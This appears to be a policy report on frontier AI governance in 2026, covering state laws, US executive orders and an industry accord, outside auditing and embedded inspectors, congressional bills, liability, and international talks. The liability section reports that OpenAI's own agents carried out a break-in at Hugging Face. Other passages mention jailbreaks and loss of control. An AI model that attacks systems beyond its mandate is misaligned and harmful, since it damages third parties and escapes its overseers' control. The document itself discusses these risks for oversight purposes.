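California mainly requires large developers to publish their own safety policies and follow them. The law does not set a minimum level of safety that these policies must meet. Developers can be punished for breaking their promises, but this also gives them a reason to promise less. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that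 Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, and that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training are easy to apply but are an imperfect guide to danger. A model distilled from a leading one, for instance, might be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. California's revenue test also gives lighter duties to a small company, even if it publishes the weights of a very capable model.

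Britain has a respected testing body, the UK AI Security Institute, but no comparable law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in regulation, including the lack of a legal power to demand access to models. The institute therefore relies on companies' cooperation for tests like those on the Astra models.

### Federal policy without a federal law

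The United States has binding federal rules on exporting AI chips and on DNA bought with federal research money, but no general federal law on the safety of frontier models. The June 2026 executive order set up only voluntary reviews and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

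In practice the government has had more influence than this suggests, as the limits on Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models that month showed. Outsiders can't easily tell what standards officials apply. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finished its testing framework in August but had not published it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should rely on evidence people can verify rather than on "institutional faith".

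A second executive order followed on 29 September, along with an accord between the White House and AI companies. The vice president presented this as working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The accord is nonbinding (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

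On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on the accord's first deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). These deadlines are public promises and are not legally binding.

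### What an outside inspector needs

An auditor can check only what the company lets them see. One who sees only the public version of a model, for example, might test its refusals without learning that the company had switched off its classifiers for some users. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice, which helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

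*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale of assurance that runs from short audits of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The accord's term "external auditor" could cover someone working at any point on this scale. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also replace one it finds too critical, which is a familiar problem in financial auditing.

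Some people want inspectors to work inside AI companies permanently. In *Send them in*, the policy writer Anton Leicht imagines a few people from an outside organisation who can read a company's internal messages, examine its records and ask to speak to its executives. Leicht argues that many of the gravest risks come from decisions about training, long before there is a finished product to test. An inspector working inside the company might hear that a team had skipped a test to meet a launch date, but one who only tests the finished model probably wouldn't.

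### Hazard levels borrowed from laboratories and reactors

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American policy outline from November 2026, proposes both embedded inspectors and an official scale of danger. It has no bill number or legal force. It compares AI with nuclear facilities, which the US Department of Energy sorts into hazard categories, and with laboratories that handle pathogens, which follow biosafety levels. Each category or level has its own required safeguards.

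NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together write a similar scale for AI. They would have six months to publish it, and it would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners based at the leading companies would then check whether each model's safeguards matched its level. The examiners would have full access to models and facilities, but no say over content moderation or business decisions.

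The outline also covers military AI, which the civilian safeguards described earlier mostly do not. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and AI for high-risk missions would need independent testing before use. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties. These rules might have led to better records of how AI contributed to targeting in Iran, but would not by themselves have corrected an outdated entry for a school.

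The main advantage of a common scale is that the companies would no longer choose the thresholds. It would also bring together the agencies that know about different parts of the risk. But the comparison with nuclear material has limits. Inspectors can measure how much plutonium a building holds, and finding a new use for it does not change the amount. A model can become more dangerous after release if users give it better tools or find a jailbreak, so examiners would have to reassess its level repeatedly. The comparison with biosafety levels is also limited, because they work by controlling a laboratory and a published model is not confined to one.

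Embedded examiners can also see a problem and fail to act. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that Fed supervisors did not do enough to make the bank fix weaknesses they had identified. Examiners therefore need the power to stop a release and superiors who will back them when they use it.

### Three bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, three proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would also set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and have it organise tests of advanced models. None would override stricter state laws.

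| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators based inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards before release or internal use |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A company needs approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

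Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would take effect in July 2028. On current trends, open-weight models would have had ample time by then to match the hacking abilities of the Astra models. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but these could not recall weights people have already downloaded.

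### What experts favoured in 2024

An older survey helps explain why so many proposals include outside checks. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts how effective 27 measures would be against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. The range was 62% to 87% for independent audits before release and 51% to 84% for filters on requests and answers.

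These are opinions about measures that mostly had little track record. The survey also told the experts to assume that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. These assumptions set aside many of the difficulties with audits described above. About 80% of the experts worked in universities or non-profits and only six of the 76 in industry, so few of them would have to make the measures work. The answers predate the laboratory trials of 2025 and 2026 and the first models that could break into simulated company networks.

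### Liability after the event

Courts can make companies pay for failures that regulators did not prevent. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on that claim yet.

The Hugging Face case may not settle much about misuse, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack. When a criminal uses a model, a court also has to decide how far the developer is responsible for the criminal's choices. The victim would need evidence that the model made a difference, which may be hard to find if the attacker used an open-weight model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This fits the Hugging Face case better than a fraud in which the model does what its user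 asks.

Liability works best when a company can afford the damage it causes. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But a company worth $100 billion can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $100 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $300 million a year would prevent more harm than it cost, but the company would lose money by adopting it. For such risks, lawsuits can't replace rules that apply before release.

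### Talks between governments

National rules cannot stop a model from being published abroad, so some governments have begun to discuss shared limits. The United States and China have made more statements than detailed commitments. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could help if one country mistakes an attack for the other's work, but it does not oblige either to restrict a model.

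The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. President Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were necessary but did not say what these would be, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, so neither country can point to an agreed text if the other ignores the agreement.

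On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The compact is still a proposal and does not bind any country.

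The compact's independent checks and incident reports would also require institutions that many countries lack. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.
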